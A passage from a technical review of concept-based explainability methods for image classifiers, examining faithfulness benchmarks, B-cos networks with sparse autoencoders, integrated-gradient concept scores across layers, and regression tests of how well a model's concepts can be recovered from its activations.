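### Benchmark results

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven extraction methods with five concepts per output. One of them, CDISCO, gets its concepts from a singular value decomposition and scores them with gradients. The results for the ResNet-50 on Caltech-101 were:

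| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Sparse autoencoders had the lowest errors, but Kumar and Ahuja consider even those errors significant and conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The 2025 preprint of *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* tests two more convolutional networks, VGG11 and InceptionV3. Sparse autoencoders again had the lowest errors on both, although their probability error on VGG11 was still 0.567.

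The ranking changed in a second task, in which a MobileNetV2 predicted which attributes from a list applied to a face. MCD had the lowest logit error, 2.83 compared with 3.16 for the autoencoder, and its surrogate matched the model on 96.6% of attributes, compared with 81.9% for the autoencoder's surrogate.

The third task used a ViT to estimate people's ages. Only two methods could be tested, because ICE and CRAFT need non-negative activations, ConceptSHAP only handles classification, and MCD and HU-MCD are incompatible with the ViT. The autoencoder's predictions differed from the model's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The model's own age estimates were off by 5.14 years. The benchmark therefore can't show whether concept explanations are more faithful for convolutional networks or for transformers.

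Kumar and Ahuja also varied the number of concepts. With more concepts, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while the sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. The other four methods improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when there were few concepts, whereas the HU-MCD paper had reported a general advantage based on a deletion test.

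### SURF's own assumptions

SURF requires importance scores to be weights, meaning the change in the logit per unit of a concept, but many scores are not. For the toy image with only fur and grass, the right weights are 1.5 and −0.5, which predict a logit of 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.7. Integrated gradients give 3 and −0.5, which are the weights already multiplied by the concept coefficients. Using them directly would count the coefficients twice and predict 5.7. Total Sobol indices can't serve as weights either, because they have no sign.

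This probably affects the benchmark, because CRAFT is scored with its Sobol indices and ICE with its TCAV scores. On the ResNet-50, CRAFT's errors of 3.19 and 0.878 nearly match the fully random explanation's 3.17 and 0.883. Yet CRAFT's surrogate predicts the model's top class for 90.6% of images, compared with 1.3% for the random one. One possible reason is that multiplying by small Sobol indices makes the predicted logits nearly equal. If the surrogate gave all 101 classes the same probability and the model gave its top class about 0.89, the probability error would be 0.88.

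On the face task, CRAFT's surrogate agrees with the model on only 19.6% of attributes, whereas random guessing would agree on about half. Neither NMF coefficients nor Sobol indices can be negative, so no concept can count as evidence against an attribute. If most attributes are absent from most faces, a surrogate that almost always predicts "present" would have similarly low agreement.

Scale and sign don't fully explain the results. CRAFT's predicted outputs for the ResNet-50 have a rank correlation of only 0.068 with the model's, and rescaling the predictions wouldn't change that. But the MCD methods had an advantage, since the preprint sets their importance to the dot product of the concept direction with the classifier's weights, which is exactly what SURF needs. The benchmark doesn't include NMF with integrated gradients, the combination that Fel and colleagues used and that Kondapaneni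 and colleagues used for ResNets.

For that combination, dividing each integrated gradients score at the penultimate layer by its coefficient gives the weight v_i · w_c. SURF's surrogate then predicts the logit of the reconstruction, and its error for a class is the size of the residual's contribution, |(a − uV) · w_c|. In the toy dog class, the error is 0.5, because the reconstruction's logit is 2.7 and the actual logit is 2.2. SURF would measure this error and the three tests by Fel and colleagues do not, which is a good reason to report both.

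With these weights, SURF's surrogate is also identical to ICE's. Kumar and Ahuja consider ICE's surrogate too complicated because it rebuilds the activation first and, in their check, needs about 614,000 operations compared with SURF's 200. But with a linear head, one can compute the products v_i · w_c once and reuse them, which removes the difference.

Another assumption is that an explanation should predict the logits of all classes. For methods with one dictionary per class, such as CRAFT, ICE and the MCD methods, SURF applies all 101 dictionaries to every image, so the dictionary for "dog" also has to predict the "dog" logit for a picture of a teapot. Kumar and Ahuja name this as a main reason for the large errors. Finding out which features of a dog photograph raise the "dog" logit doesn't require the other dictionaries, but explaining why the model chose "dog" over "wolf" requires accurate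 predictions for both classes.

A low SURF error can be misleading too, because a surrogate may predict the logit well with weights that differ from the head's. Suppose that in every image the residual lowers the dog logit by 0.25 for each unit of fur. A weight of 1.25 for fur would then predict the logit perfectly, although the head gives the fur direction a weight of 1.5. The surrogate's predictions would depend on the correlation between fur and the residual's effect, and could fail on images where that correlation doesn't hold.

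Finally, SURF only works at the last layer. At earlier layers, the output couldn't be computed as a weighted sum of the concepts, even if they were described perfectly. Kumar and Ahuja leave this case to future work.

### Networks with exact concept contributions

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the residual by inserting a sparse autoencoder into the network. The layers above it receive only the reconstruction uV instead of the original activation, so the concepts completely determine the output.

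This alone would not divide the output among the concepts, because the layers above may be nonlinear. FaCT therefore uses B-cos networks, which replace the usual layers with units of the form

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is a weight vector of length one and B sets how strongly the unit favours inputs that point in the same direction as ŵ. For any given input, the second factor is just a number, so the unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A stack of such layers also amounts to a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the input. There are no constant terms, so each logit is exactly the sum of the concept contributions, even when the autoencoder sits in an early layer.

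"Exact" here means that the contributions add up to the output. Removing a concept can lower the output by a different amount than its contribution, because the weights change as well. For example, a single unit with B = 2 and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and an input of 3 for fur and 4 for whiskers has an output of 5, with 1.8 from fur and 3.2 from whiskers. Without fur, the input no longer points in the same direction as ŵ, and the output drops to 2.56, a decrease of 2.44 rather than 1.8.

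Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT's contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance, using 50 ImageNet classes and eight images per class. The logit and accuracy fell faster than with plain gradients or Sobol indices, especially at earlier layers. Some of the sharp early drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image. When the researchers kept these concepts, the sharp drop disappeared, but FaCT's contributions still did better than the other two scores.

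The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers estimated Sobol indices with 4 base masks instead of CRAFT's 32, so the estimates may have been poor. Even with 4 masks, the method needed more than 32,000 passes per image for up to 16,384 concepts. The researchers also left out integrated gradients and gradient times input, which would have been harder to beat because they take the amount of each concept into account, as FaCT's contributions do.

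Adding the autoencoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% in two convolutional networks and a ViT, compared with the same B-cos networks without it. This comparison does not include any accuracy difference between B-cos and ordinary networks. Accuracy also depends on how many concepts may be active at each position. In the ViT, 32 were enough in the last three blocks tested, but an earlier block needed 64. The autoencoder added little computing time. One DenseNet took between 108 and 112 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 104 seconds without it.

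FaCT uses the same concepts for all classes, so one can compare the evidence for two classes directly. In one example, the model classified a basketball photograph as volleyball. Concepts for the ball, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to the logits for both sports. For the same photograph, CRAFT applied to a ResNet-50 found a "floor" concept for each class but could not show that the two were related.

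FaCT explains a network designed for the purpose, so its exact contributions can't be carried over to an ordinary, already trained ResNet or ViT. Exact contributions also don't guarantee that people can understand the concepts. In a study, 38 volunteers found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the network's own channels, but they still gave some of FaCT's concepts low ratings.

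## Integrated gradients for chosen concepts and for earlier layers

Most of the scores so far apply to concepts that an algorithm extracted near the end of the network. Integrated gradients can also measure how much a concept chosen by a person matters, such as lipstick in a classifier that predicts gender. They can also be applied to earlier layers, where a concept such as "dog leg" takes shape. In both cases, the scores become harder to interpret.

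### What changes at an earlier layer

In a convolutional network, the activation at an earlier layer is a grid of vectors, one for each position in the image. A concept therefore has a separate coefficient at every position, and its score is a sum over positions. Where the concept appears makes no difference just before global average pooling, but it does several layers earlier, because the next filters combine neighbouring positions. For example, a nose below two eyes can have a different effect from a nose above them.

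The head is also nonlinear, so the scores depend on the integration path. Suppose the later layers multiply the coefficients of fur and whiskers, and both are 1 in the image and 0 at the baseline. Along the straight line, each concept scores 0.5. If the path first raises fur from 0 to 1 and then raises whiskers, fur scores 0, because it has no effect while whiskers are absent, and whiskers score 1. Both results satisfy completeness. With a linear head, every path gives the same scores.

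For some nonlinear heads, integrated gradients still equal gradient times input. If the later layers consist only of filters, ReLUs and pooling, and add no constants, then scaling the activation down scales the logit by the same factor, so the gradient is the same all along the line to zero. Real networks add constants, so the two methods differ, but perhaps by less than the depth of the head suggests.

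The integrated methods below all follow straight lines, but some scale the activations and others scale the pixels. As an image fades to black, its activations usually move along a curve, so the two kinds of path can give different scores for the same concept.

### Concepts defined by example images

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, combine integrated gradients with a concept that the user defines through example images, as in TCAV. Their method works at any layer of a convolutional network that outputs a grid of channels. For a class c, it has five steps:

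1. Subtract the average activation of random images from the average activation of the examples, then average over positions. The result is one number p_i per channel, which is high if the concept activates channel i.
2. For a new image with channels F_i, compute the concept map M = ReLU(Σ_i p_i F_i). Clip and rescale it to a map M̂ between 0 and 1, using typical high values in the random images and in the examples as the two limits.
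3. Apply integrated gradients to the channels, with a baseline of zero: IG_i = F_i × ∫₀¹ ∂z_c(αF)/∂F_i dα, separately at each position.
4. Set negative attributions to zero. Rescale the rest so that they add up to the rise in the class logit from the baseline, divided by the largest such rise for any class. Call the result ÎG_i.
5. Set negative p_i to zero and divide by the largest one to get p̂_i. The score is then

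a = Σ_positions M̂ × (Σ_i p̂_i ÎG_i)

For example, suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, and "zebra" is the class with the largest rise, so its attributions add up to 1. The first channel has attributions of 0.667 and 0 at the two positions, and the second has 0.083 and 0.25. If "striped" has channel weights of 1 and 0.25 and a map that is 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, its score is 0.667 + 0.25 × 0.083 = 0.69.

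A second concept with the same weights and map, such as "black and white", would also score 0.69. The scores of several concepts can therefore add up to more than 1, and De Santis and colleagues warn against reading them as parts of a whole. The score can't be negative, so a user can't tell a concept that counts against the class from one that is irrelevant. The rescaling also hides how far the logit rose, since the attributions for the class with the largest rise always add up to 1.

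To test the method, De Santis and colleagues trained five small networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras, the classes from TCAV's caption experiment. They tagged 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each network's training images by adding a coloured square with the letter C, T or Z. They tested each network on 200 images per class with the wrong tag. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have relied more on the object than on the tag.

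Accuracy fell fastest for cucumbers. They carried the taxi tag in the test, and the networks mostly classified them as taxis. The attributions for "cucumber" and for the T tag closely followed this change in accuracy. TCAV, by contrast, gave high scores to both objects and tags in all the networks trained with tags, even as accuracy fell.

The network trained only on tagged images classified every image without a C or T tag as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z tag a score near zero. But because it used a zero baseline and only positive attributions, it could not show that the absence of the other two tags was the evidence for "zebra".

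The experiment used the last convolutional layer, which is followed by global average pooling. If only a linear classifier comes after the pooling, the head is linear, and the experiment provides little evidence about earlier layers. A linear head would also put TCAV at its usual disadvantage.

The method can help explain individual mistakes in full-sized networks. One network classified an ox as a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. Attributions were usually highest in the last layer, but for "golf ball", the concepts "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes had more effect at earlier layers. The calculation used 300 integration steps and took one to two minutes for seven layers of one image.

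### Concepts that are not directions

Visual-TCAV assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction in activation space. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, drop this assumption. They train a concept model q, which takes an activation and predicts how strongly the concept is present. It shares the classifier's lower layers and has its own copy of the upper layers, fine-tuned on concept labels, so q can be nonlinear. The importance of a single concept is

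CG = (∇q · ∇g) / ‖∇q‖²

where both gradients are taken with respect to the activation at the layer where the two models part. To increase q by one small unit, the shortest possible move in activation space is ∇q/‖∇q‖². The formula gives the change in the class score along this move.

If q is linear, with q(a) = v · a, the formula becomes v · ∇g/‖v‖². This is TCAV's directional derivative divided once more by the length of v. In the toy example, suppose v is the fur vector (2, 0, 1) and the dog class has weights (0.5, −1, 0.5). The result is 1.5/5 = 0.3, whereas the slope for the fur coefficient in the dictionary was 1.5. The numbers differ because a unit of fur is defined differently in each case. In the dictionary, one more unit adds all of v to the activation. Here, one more unit raises v · a by 1, which requires adding only a fifth of v.

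Bai and colleagues first tried the method on a made-up function, a weighted sum of two concepts that were sine functions of the inputs, so the true slopes were known. Their method estimated these slopes with a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.035 to 0.066 for linear concept vectors at three layers. Some of this gap may come from a difference in units, because TCAV's derivative divides by the length of v only once and so doesn't estimate the slope per unit of the concept.

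They then used photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 attributes, such as bill shape and eye colour. For each photograph, they ranked the attributes by importance and counted how many of the bird's labelled attributes were in the top 30. Concept Gradients put 98% of the labelled attributes in the top 30 on each of three convolutional networks, while TCAV put 61% to 73% there. A random order would put about 27% there.

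However, this experiment tests whether the highest-scoring attributes are present in the bird, not whether the classifier uses them. If a classifier ignored bill shape, a faithful explanation would give bill shape a low score and would therefore do worse in this experiment.

The formula also has a version for many concepts at once, which measures the effect of changing one concept while the others stay fixed. With this version, the share fell to 31% on Inception v3, barely better than a random order. Bird attributes often occur together, so changing one while holding the others fixed may have little effect. Scoring concepts one at a time is therefore better for finding which ones go with a class, although the scores of correlated concepts will partly reflect the same evidence.

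Concept Gradients (CG) use the slope at a single point, so they can miss a concept whose effect has saturated. Their scores also don't add up to the output. Visual-TCAV integrates along a path but needs linear concepts. One could in principle evaluate the CG formula along a path, but the result would also depend on how well q predicts the concept for the artificial activations on that path.

### From one layer's concepts to the next

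Integrated gradients can also explain a concept in a later layer. *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls this Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG). The calculation is the same as for a class, except that the output is the target concept's strength instead of a logit.

They first built a dictionary for each layer of a ResNet-50. From each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they took the activation vector at one position, favouring positions that contributed more to the class logit so that sky and grass would not dominate. They then clustered these vectors with a version of K-means that repeatedly splits clusters in two, producing eight times as many concepts as the layer has channels. The dictionaries cover all classes, so the same concept can appear in the explanations of two bird species.

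Let u_pq be the coefficient of concept q at position p in the earlier layer. Its contribution to concept t in the later layer is

GIG(q → t) = Σ_p u_pq ∫₀¹ ∂[Σ_i x_i(α) · v̄_t]/∂u_pq dα

Here x_i(α) is the later layer's activation at position i when all coefficients in the earlier layer are multiplied by α, and v̄_t is the target concept vector scaled to length one. The contributions of all earlier concepts sum to the total projection onto the target minus the projection when the earlier activation is zero.

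Kim, Han and colleagues connect the strongest contributions in a graph that runs from early layers to the class. In the graph for a photograph of a foxhound, they highlight concepts they named "eye" in the second of the network's four stages, "rounded cone" and "dog leg" in the third, and "dog body" in the fourth. The best match for "rounded cone" among the photographs was a folded arm, so this concept seems to be a general shape that dogs share with other things. In the graph for a house finch, a "red" concept from a lower layer contributes to a "bird chest" concept higher up, although most of the photograph is grey background.

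Projection can attribute a contribution to the wrong concept when concept vectors overlap. In the toy dictionary, a patch of pure grass has the activation (0, 1, 1). Its fur coefficient is 0, but its projection onto the fur direction is 0.45, because fur and grass overlap in the third entry. An earlier concept that helps detect grass would also appear to contribute to fur.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, reduce this problem in a successor to GIG. They replace the projection with

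S = Σ_i u_it cos(x_i, v_t)

where u_it is the target concept's own coefficient at position i, so positions without the target no longer count. The framework also labels each activation vector with its instance-specific effective receptive field, or iERF, a map of the pixels that produced the vector in that particular image.

The cosine depends only on direction, so if scaling the earlier activations mostly changes the length of the later ones, the cosine stays nearly constant along most of the path and changes only where the scaling factor is close to zero. Approximating the integral then takes many small steps there, as it does when the head includes a layer normalisation.

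### Testing links between layers

To test such links, both papers adapt C-Deletion and C-Insertion to remove or restore the earlier layer's concepts in order of their contribution to one target concept. After each step, they run the activations up to the later layer and measure the target's maximum across positions, as a share of its original value. Using the maximum makes sense because a concept such as a dog's nose may fill only one or two positions.

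Kim, Han and colleagues compared GIG only with a random order, on 20 images, which is an easy test to pass. Kim, Han and Kwak used 100 images and four established methods:

- Gradient times input.
- DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value at the baseline.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network by fixed rules.
- SHAP, which approximates Shapley values.

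Integrated gradients did best across the five pairs of layers, with the steepest fall in deletion and the fastest rise in insertion. This is useful because the optimality proof by Fel and colleagues covers only the penultimate layer. In insertion, the target sometimes rose above its original value because the concepts that weaken it rank last and had not yet been added back.

Like the original tests, this one can't detect what the dictionary leaves out. In the layers for which Kim, Han and Kwak give reconstruction errors, the residual is between 37% and 69% as long as the activation. Each link also uses its own reconstruction of the earlier layer. Even if "eye" contributes strongly to "rounded cone" and "rounded cone" to "dog leg", the eye may not have raised the foxhound logit along this route, because the part of the rounded cone that came from the eye might not be the part that mattered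 for the leg.

Kim, Han and Kwak present their graphs as a way to generate plausible explanations and don't claim to identify causes. One graph explains an adversarial attack, in which tiny pixel changes made the network classify a border collie as a sea slug. In it, a strong concept for black and white stripes, which normally comes from the dog's fur, combines with a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept to form a "sea slug" concept at a higher layer. One could check this explanation by removing the wrinkle concept and seeing whether the network recognises the dog again.

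### Tokens in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, apply integrated gradients to the vectors, or tokens, that enter the last attention layer. They scale all tokens from zero to their actual values in 50 steps. If T_ij is entry j of token i, the score of the token for class c is

S_i = Σ_j T_ij × (1/50) Σ_k ∂z_c((k/50)T)/∂T_ij

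where k runs from 1 to 50. Because the formula sums over all entries of a token, it shows which parts of the image matter without separating the concepts found there. A concept score sums over positions instead. In the toy dog example, fur contributed 3 and grass −0.5. Suppose these contributions come from two patches:

| | Fur | Grass | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Patch 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
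| Concept score | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The token scores are the row sums and the concept scores are the column sums. A token score of 0.5 could also come from a patch with a little fur and no grass. Any residual the dictionary leaves forms an extra column, which token scores include and concept scores usually leave out.

Brocki and colleagues found that their method works far better on tokens after layer normalisation than before it. The reason is mathematical, at least for the version that uses a single gradient. In the last block, the class token receives information from a patch only through the patch's normalised token. Since normalisation cancels changes in the length of the token vector, gradient times input gives every patch a score near zero when it is computed before normalisation.

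They tested the scores on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that contain several objects by blurring pixels and recording the class logit. Fidelity compares blurring the least important pixels first with blurring the most important first. Box sensitivity is based on the correlation between the importance inside a random square and the change in the logit when the square is blurred. Class discrimination is how much fidelity drops when the scores come from a different object in the same photograph. Higher is better for all three.

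| Method | Fidelity | Box sensitivity | Class discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, single gradient | 632 | 12.2 | 739 |
| Tokens, integrated gradients | 669 | 13.0 | 708 |
| Tokens, averaged over noise | 827 | 12.4 | 823 |
| Pixels, integrated gradients | 574 | 7.6 | 540 |
| Relevance propagation | 643 | 10.0 | 293 |

Using tokens instead of pixels helped more than integrating. Averaging over random noise did better than integrating on two of the three measures, but on a random sample of ImageNet, relevance propagation had the highest fidelity. The token scores explain only the last block and the classifier, not how the earlier blocks produced the tokens.

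A variant of the method uses concepts by replacing the class logit with the similarity between the image's final class token and the average class token of some example images. With ten pictures of stripes as examples, the map highlights a zebra's body but not a cheetah's. The map shows where the model detects stripes in the image, but it doesn't measure how much stripes contribute to the "zebra" prediction.

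### From a concept back to pixels

Locating a concept in the image is especially useful in transformers, where a concept can be active at a position unrelated to its meaning. Kim, Han and Kwak describe a sparse autoencoder feature they call "despair". In one image, it is most active in a patch of background, but tracing the activation back to the pixels leads to spilled pills elsewhere. Another feature responds to three round objects, to two dogs with a person, and to the digit 3 on a ball.

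To test such maps, they added patches to a blank image in order of importance and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. A version of relevance propagation designed for transformers did best, closely followed by integrated gradients. Both generally did better than ranking patches by where the feature is active. The advantage of integrated gradients between layers of a ResNet therefore does not hold for every task and architecture.

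*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) first chooses a set of concepts that guarantees the prediction, then traces only those concepts back to the pixels. It treats each neuron in the penultimate layer as a concept. A set of neurons is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the predicted class the same, whatever values the other neurons take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any neuron from it would break this guarantee.

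The method needs a linear classifier and neurons with limited values, here between 0 and 1. Let Δ_q be the weight of neuron q for the predicted class minus its weight for a rival class, and δ the difference between the two constants. If the neurons in the set S keep their values a_q, the smallest possible lead over the rival is

Γ(S) = δ + Σ_{q in S} a_q Δ_q + Σ_{q not in S} min(0, Δ_q)

The set is sufficient if Γ(S) is positive for every rival. The algorithm starts with all neurons and removes them one at a time as long as the set remains sufficient.

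Minimal sufficient sets can include neurons that integrated gradients scores as zero. Suppose a network chooses "dog" over "cat", with δ = 0, and three neurons have weight differences of 2, 1 and −3 and values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0. The first two neurons are not sufficient, because the third could rise to 1 and reduce the lead of "dog" from 2.6 to −0.4. The first and third together are sufficient, with a lead of at least 1.8. The third neuron is inactive, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline would score it zero, but every sufficient set must include it because the prediction depends on the absence of this evidence for "cat".

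The second and third neurons are also a minimal set, with a lead of at least 0.8, so the explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm removes neurons. A minimal set can also be large. For a network that used 512 neurons to distinguish cats, dogs and birds, the best removal rule left 354 neurons on average, and a much faster rule left 372. The sets are probably this large because the guarantee covers every combination of values between 0 and 1, including many that no photograph would produce.

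Hoarau and colleagues make the heatmap by applying integrated gradients to each neuron in the set, along a path from a black image to the photograph. They multiply each neuron's map by its weight for the predicted class and add up the results. The guarantee applies to the neurons but not to the highlighted pixels. Changing the rest of the photograph could change the values of the chosen neurons, and so could change the prediction, even if the highlighted pixels stayed the same.

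## Reconstructing a model's concepts from its own activations

A concept's importance score depends on its coefficients, which measure how much of the concept an image contains. Kondapaneni and colleagues test how well a simple regression can recover these coefficients from activations. They start with activations from the model that the concepts came from, as a control for their comparison of different models. If a regression can't predict a ResNet-50's concepts from the ResNet-50's own activations, a failure with another model's activations would show little about how the two models differ.

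### The regression, step by step

For each model and class, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Sample 100 images that the model assigns to the class, cut each one into 16 patches, and record the activation of every patch.
2. Factorise the activations into ten concepts, using NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for ViTs.
3. Keep the dictionary V fixed and compute the coefficients of further patches with non-negative least squares. For each patch, this finds the u that minimises ‖a − uV‖² without any negative entries. These are the "true" coefficients.
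4. Rescale every activation entry and every coefficient to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
5. Fit a linear rule that predicts the coefficients from the activations.
6. Do this for five different folds (subsets) of the training images and average the five sets of weights.
7. Apply the averaged rule to images from the validation or test set, undo the rescaling, and compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true coefficients of each concept.

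This correlation is the same-model concept similarity, or SMCS.

The linear rule is a lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of its weights. If A contains the activations of n patches, U their concept coefficients and B the regression weights, the lasso minimises

(1/n) Σ (AB − U)² + λ Σ |B|

where the first sum runs over all the prediction errors and the second over all the weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so each prediction uses only some of the activation entries. Kondapaneni and colleagues use λ = 0.1. They want a sparse rule partly because it overfits less, and overfitting is a real risk here. They train on at least 5 and at most 200 images, which is 80 to 3,200 patches, while a ResNet-50 activation has 2,048 entries. With 80 patches, an unpenalised rule could fit the training data perfectly in infinitely many ways.

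Pearson correlation ignores scale. If every predicted coefficient were half the true one, SMCS would still be 1, but the activation rebuilt from those predictions would be half the right size. Kondapaneni and colleagues also computed Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, and left it out because the results were very similar.

The "true" coefficients come from step 3, not from outside knowledge of the images. A high SMCS therefore shows that a linear rule can read the coefficients off the activation, but not that the dictionary found the right concepts.

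### Six models and a scatter plot

Kondapaneni and colleagues used two ResNets and four ViTs. Two of the ViTs, DINO and MAE, first learned from ImageNet without labels. DINO learned to give matching outputs for different crops of an image, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. The researchers then fine-tuned both on NABirds, a labelled collection of North American bird photographs.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Activation entries | Factorisation | Reconstruction error |
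|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 70.6% | 512 | NMF | 176.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 2,048 | NMF | 205.5 |
| ViT-S | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 81.3% | 384 | Semi-NMF | 926.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 85.8% | 1,024 | Semi-NMF | 1,650.8 |
| DINO ViT-B | ImageNet without labels, then NABirds | 71.2% | 768 | Semi-NMF | 191.0 |
| MAE ViT-B | ImageNet without labels, then NABirds | 71.2% | 768 | Semi-NMF | 656.5 |

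The accuracies of DINO and MAE are for NABirds and the others are for ImageNet.

For each model, Kondapaneni and colleagues plotted every concept's SMCS against its importance, measured with concept integrated gradients. They report that more important concepts tend to be easier to reconstruct in ResNets, but that for some ViTs "there can be important learned concepts that are hard to predict". SMCS was also well above the cross-model scores, as expected when a model predicts its own concepts.

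The only evidence for the difference between the two families is this scatter plot, in an appendix meant to show that the regression task is feasible. Kondapaneni and colleagues give no correlation between SMCS and importance and no count of the important concepts that were hard to predict. They call SMCS "significantly higher" than the cross-model scores but don't report a statistical test. The front page of their code repository has no SMCS values either, and it lists scripts only for the comparison of the two ResNets and for an experiment with an artificial concept. Comparisons involving ViTs are still on the to-do list.

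The finding describes a trend for ResNets but exceptions for ViTs, and both could be true of the same model. With ten concepts for each of 1,000 classes, an ImageNet model can have up to 10,000 points in the plot, so a ViT could show the same upward trend as a ResNet and still have dozens of important concepts with a low SMCS. Computing the rank correlation between SMCS and importance within each class, then averaging it over each model's classes, would show whether the trend differs.

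### Why a model can't fully predict its own concepts

Kondapaneni and colleagues argue that a model can't perfectly predict its own concepts because the factorisation has some reconstruction error.

Reconstruction error alone doesn't have this effect. In the toy example with fur and grass, a fixed formula gave the exact least-squares coefficient whatever the residual. The same holds for any dictionary with linearly independent concept vectors, where ordinary least squares gives

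u = aVᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix that multiplies a contains fixed weights that depend only on the dictionary. With enough data and no penalty, a linear regression would find these weights and score exactly 1. The shortfall must come from the non-negativity constraint, the lasso penalty and the limited data.

For example, with the concept vectors v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (1, 1) and the activation a = (1, 2), the linear solution is u = (−1, 2), which reproduces a exactly. Non-negative least squares doesn't allow −1, so it sets u_1 to 0. The best remaining choice for u_2 is 1.5, which gives the reconstruction (1.5, 1.5). The constraint changes both coefficients, including the one that was already positive, and leaves a residual of (−0.5, 0.5).

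For this dictionary, the coefficients of any activation (a_1, a_2) are:

| Activation | u_1 | u_2 |
|---|---|---|
| a_2 lies between 0 and a_1 | a_1 − a_2 | a_2 |
| a_2 exceeds a_1, and a_1 + a_2 is positive | 0 | (a_1 + a_2)/2 |
| a_1 is positive and a_2 is negative | a_1 | 0 |
| All other cases | 0 | 0 |

The coefficients are linear within each row, but no single linear rule covers all four rows. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) gives the general result that projecting a point onto a whole subspace is linear, while projecting it onto a part of the subspace with flat boundaries is only piecewise linear. The non-negative combinations of a few concept vectors form such a part.

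*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) explains that within one piece, where the same concepts stay active, the least-squares residual is perpendicular to each active concept. In the example, the only active concept is (1, 1), and its dot product with the residual (−0.5, 0.5) is zero. The residual therefore again has no influence on the coefficients within a row of the table, but the linear rule can't account for changes in which concepts are active.

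A rough calculation suggests that this can lower the SMCS a lot. Suppose the concept vectors are orthogonal, so that the constraint replaces negative coefficients with zero, and the activations follow a normal distribution. If a concept is active in 90% of patches, the best linear rule reaches a correlation of 0.98 with the true coefficients. The maximum falls to 0.86 for a concept that is active in half of the patches, and to 0.52 for one that is active in a tenth. Neither more data nor removing the penalty would raise these limits. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so these numbers are only a guide, but a rare concept can have a low SMCS even when the activation determines it completely.

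The lasso penalty causes a different kind of loss. When the rescaled activation entries are uncorrelated, the formula above shrinks each weight by λ/2, or 0.05, and sets it to zero if it would change sign. (Many software libraries put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, in which case the reduction is 0.1.) Shrinking all the weights in proportion would not change a Pearson correlation, but removing some does. Suppose a concept coefficient is an exact weighted sum of 257 entries, one with a correlation of 0.6 with the coefficient and the other 256 with correlations of 0.05 each. The lasso keeps only the first entry, so its prediction has a correlation of 0.6 with the coefficient instead of 1. If the coefficient depended equally on ten entries, the lasso would keep all ten and the correlation would be 1. SMCS therefore favours concepts carried by a few neurons over concepts spread thinly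 across many.

The reconstruction error can matter indirectly here. The exact least-squares formula combines many entries so that the residual cancels out. A sparse rule uses too few entries to guarantee this cancellation, so the residual acts like noise in those entries. Kondapaneni and colleagues may therefore be partly right about the factorisation, but only because their regression is also sparse or short of data.

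Kondapaneni and colleagues varied the penalty λ on the first 200 ImageNet classes. As expected, a larger λ set more weights to zero and lowered the similarity scores. They judged 0.1 to be a reasonable choice. They also tried dictionaries of 5, 10, 15 and 20 concepts. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction errors, but the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately. If reconstruction error were the main cause of low scores, the scores should have improved as the error fell. However, this is only weak evidence about SMCS, because they don't specify whether the scores are same-model or cross-model, and the word "dissimilar" suggests cross-model. They settled on ten concepts as a compromise between reducing reconstruction error and limiting computation.

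Two reruns would help separate the causes. The first would use ordinary least squares in step 3, which makes the target exactly linear. For classes with more training patches than activation entries, an unpenalised regression should then score 1, and adding the penalty back would show how much the penalty lowers the score. The second would keep the non-negative coefficients and add a ReLU to the regression, so that it could predict zero over a whole region of activations. This regression could reproduce the coefficients exactly if the concept vectors were orthogonal.

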